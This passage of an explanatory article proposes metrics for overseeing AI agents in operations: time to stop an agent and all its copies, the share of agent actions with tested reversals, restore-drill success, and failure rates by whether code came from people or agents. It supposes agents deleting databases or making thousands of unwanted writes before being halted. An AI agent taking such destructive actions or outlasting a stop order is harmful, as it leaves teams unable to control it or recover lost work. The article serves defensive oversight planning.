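DORA's metrics show how past releases went, but not whether a team could immediately stop an agent or restore what it deleted. Three further measures would help a team assess this, all of which it can collect in drills before anything goes wrong.

**Time to stop an agent** runs from the order to stop until the last change that any system accepts from the agent, its queued jobs or its other copies. The team should record the slowest result as well as the median. Suppose four drills take 40, 45, 50 and 70 seconds, and a fifth takes 25 minutes. An agent making two writes a second would make 100 changes in the median time of 50 seconds, but 3,000 in the slowest drill. That drill might have taken so long because nobody on duty could log in to the cloud account where the agent was running.

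**Share of actions with a tested reversal.** The team lists every type of change its agents are able to make and counts those whose reversal has passed a recent test:

tested share = types of change with a recently tested reversal ÷ all types of change the agents can make

The list should come from the agents' permissions, since an agent may one day use a permission it has never needed before. Suppose an agent can make 20 types of change and the team has tested reversals for 15, or 75%. Those 15 might account for 99% of the agent's calls, but if deleting a database is among the other five, most of the danger is in the remaining 1%. The team should publish the names of the untested actions beside the percentage. The tests should include cases where a reply is lost, since lost replies caused many of the duplicate charges and other repeated effects in UndoBench.

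A restore drill succeeds only if the team recovers all the missing data, keeps other people's later work and finishes within its target time. Loading a backup without an error is not enough. The team should also record the age of the restored data, because a quick restore from last week's copy may be worse than a slow one from this morning's.

Teams run too few recovery drills to prove high reliability. A team whose restores work only 78% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 monthly drills in a year. Teams learn more by varying the drills than by repeating an easy one. For example, they can use a different database, an engineer who has not done a restore before, or a backup from three weeks ago.

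Teams should also record whether each deployment's code was written by a person, by a person with AI help, or by an agent, and calculate the failure rate and recovery time for each group. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, offers a dashboard that separates AI-assisted pull requests from the rest. The company points out that a team merging ten times as many pull requests, at the same incident rate per pull request, will have ten times as many incidents.

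Harvey warns against turning metrics into targets and against comparing very different applications. Both warnings apply to the share of agent actions that have a tested reversal. A manager who demands 95% may get many tests for trivial actions and none for deleting a database. A team running a payment service should expect a lower share than one running a website, because some of its agents' actions cannot be reversed.
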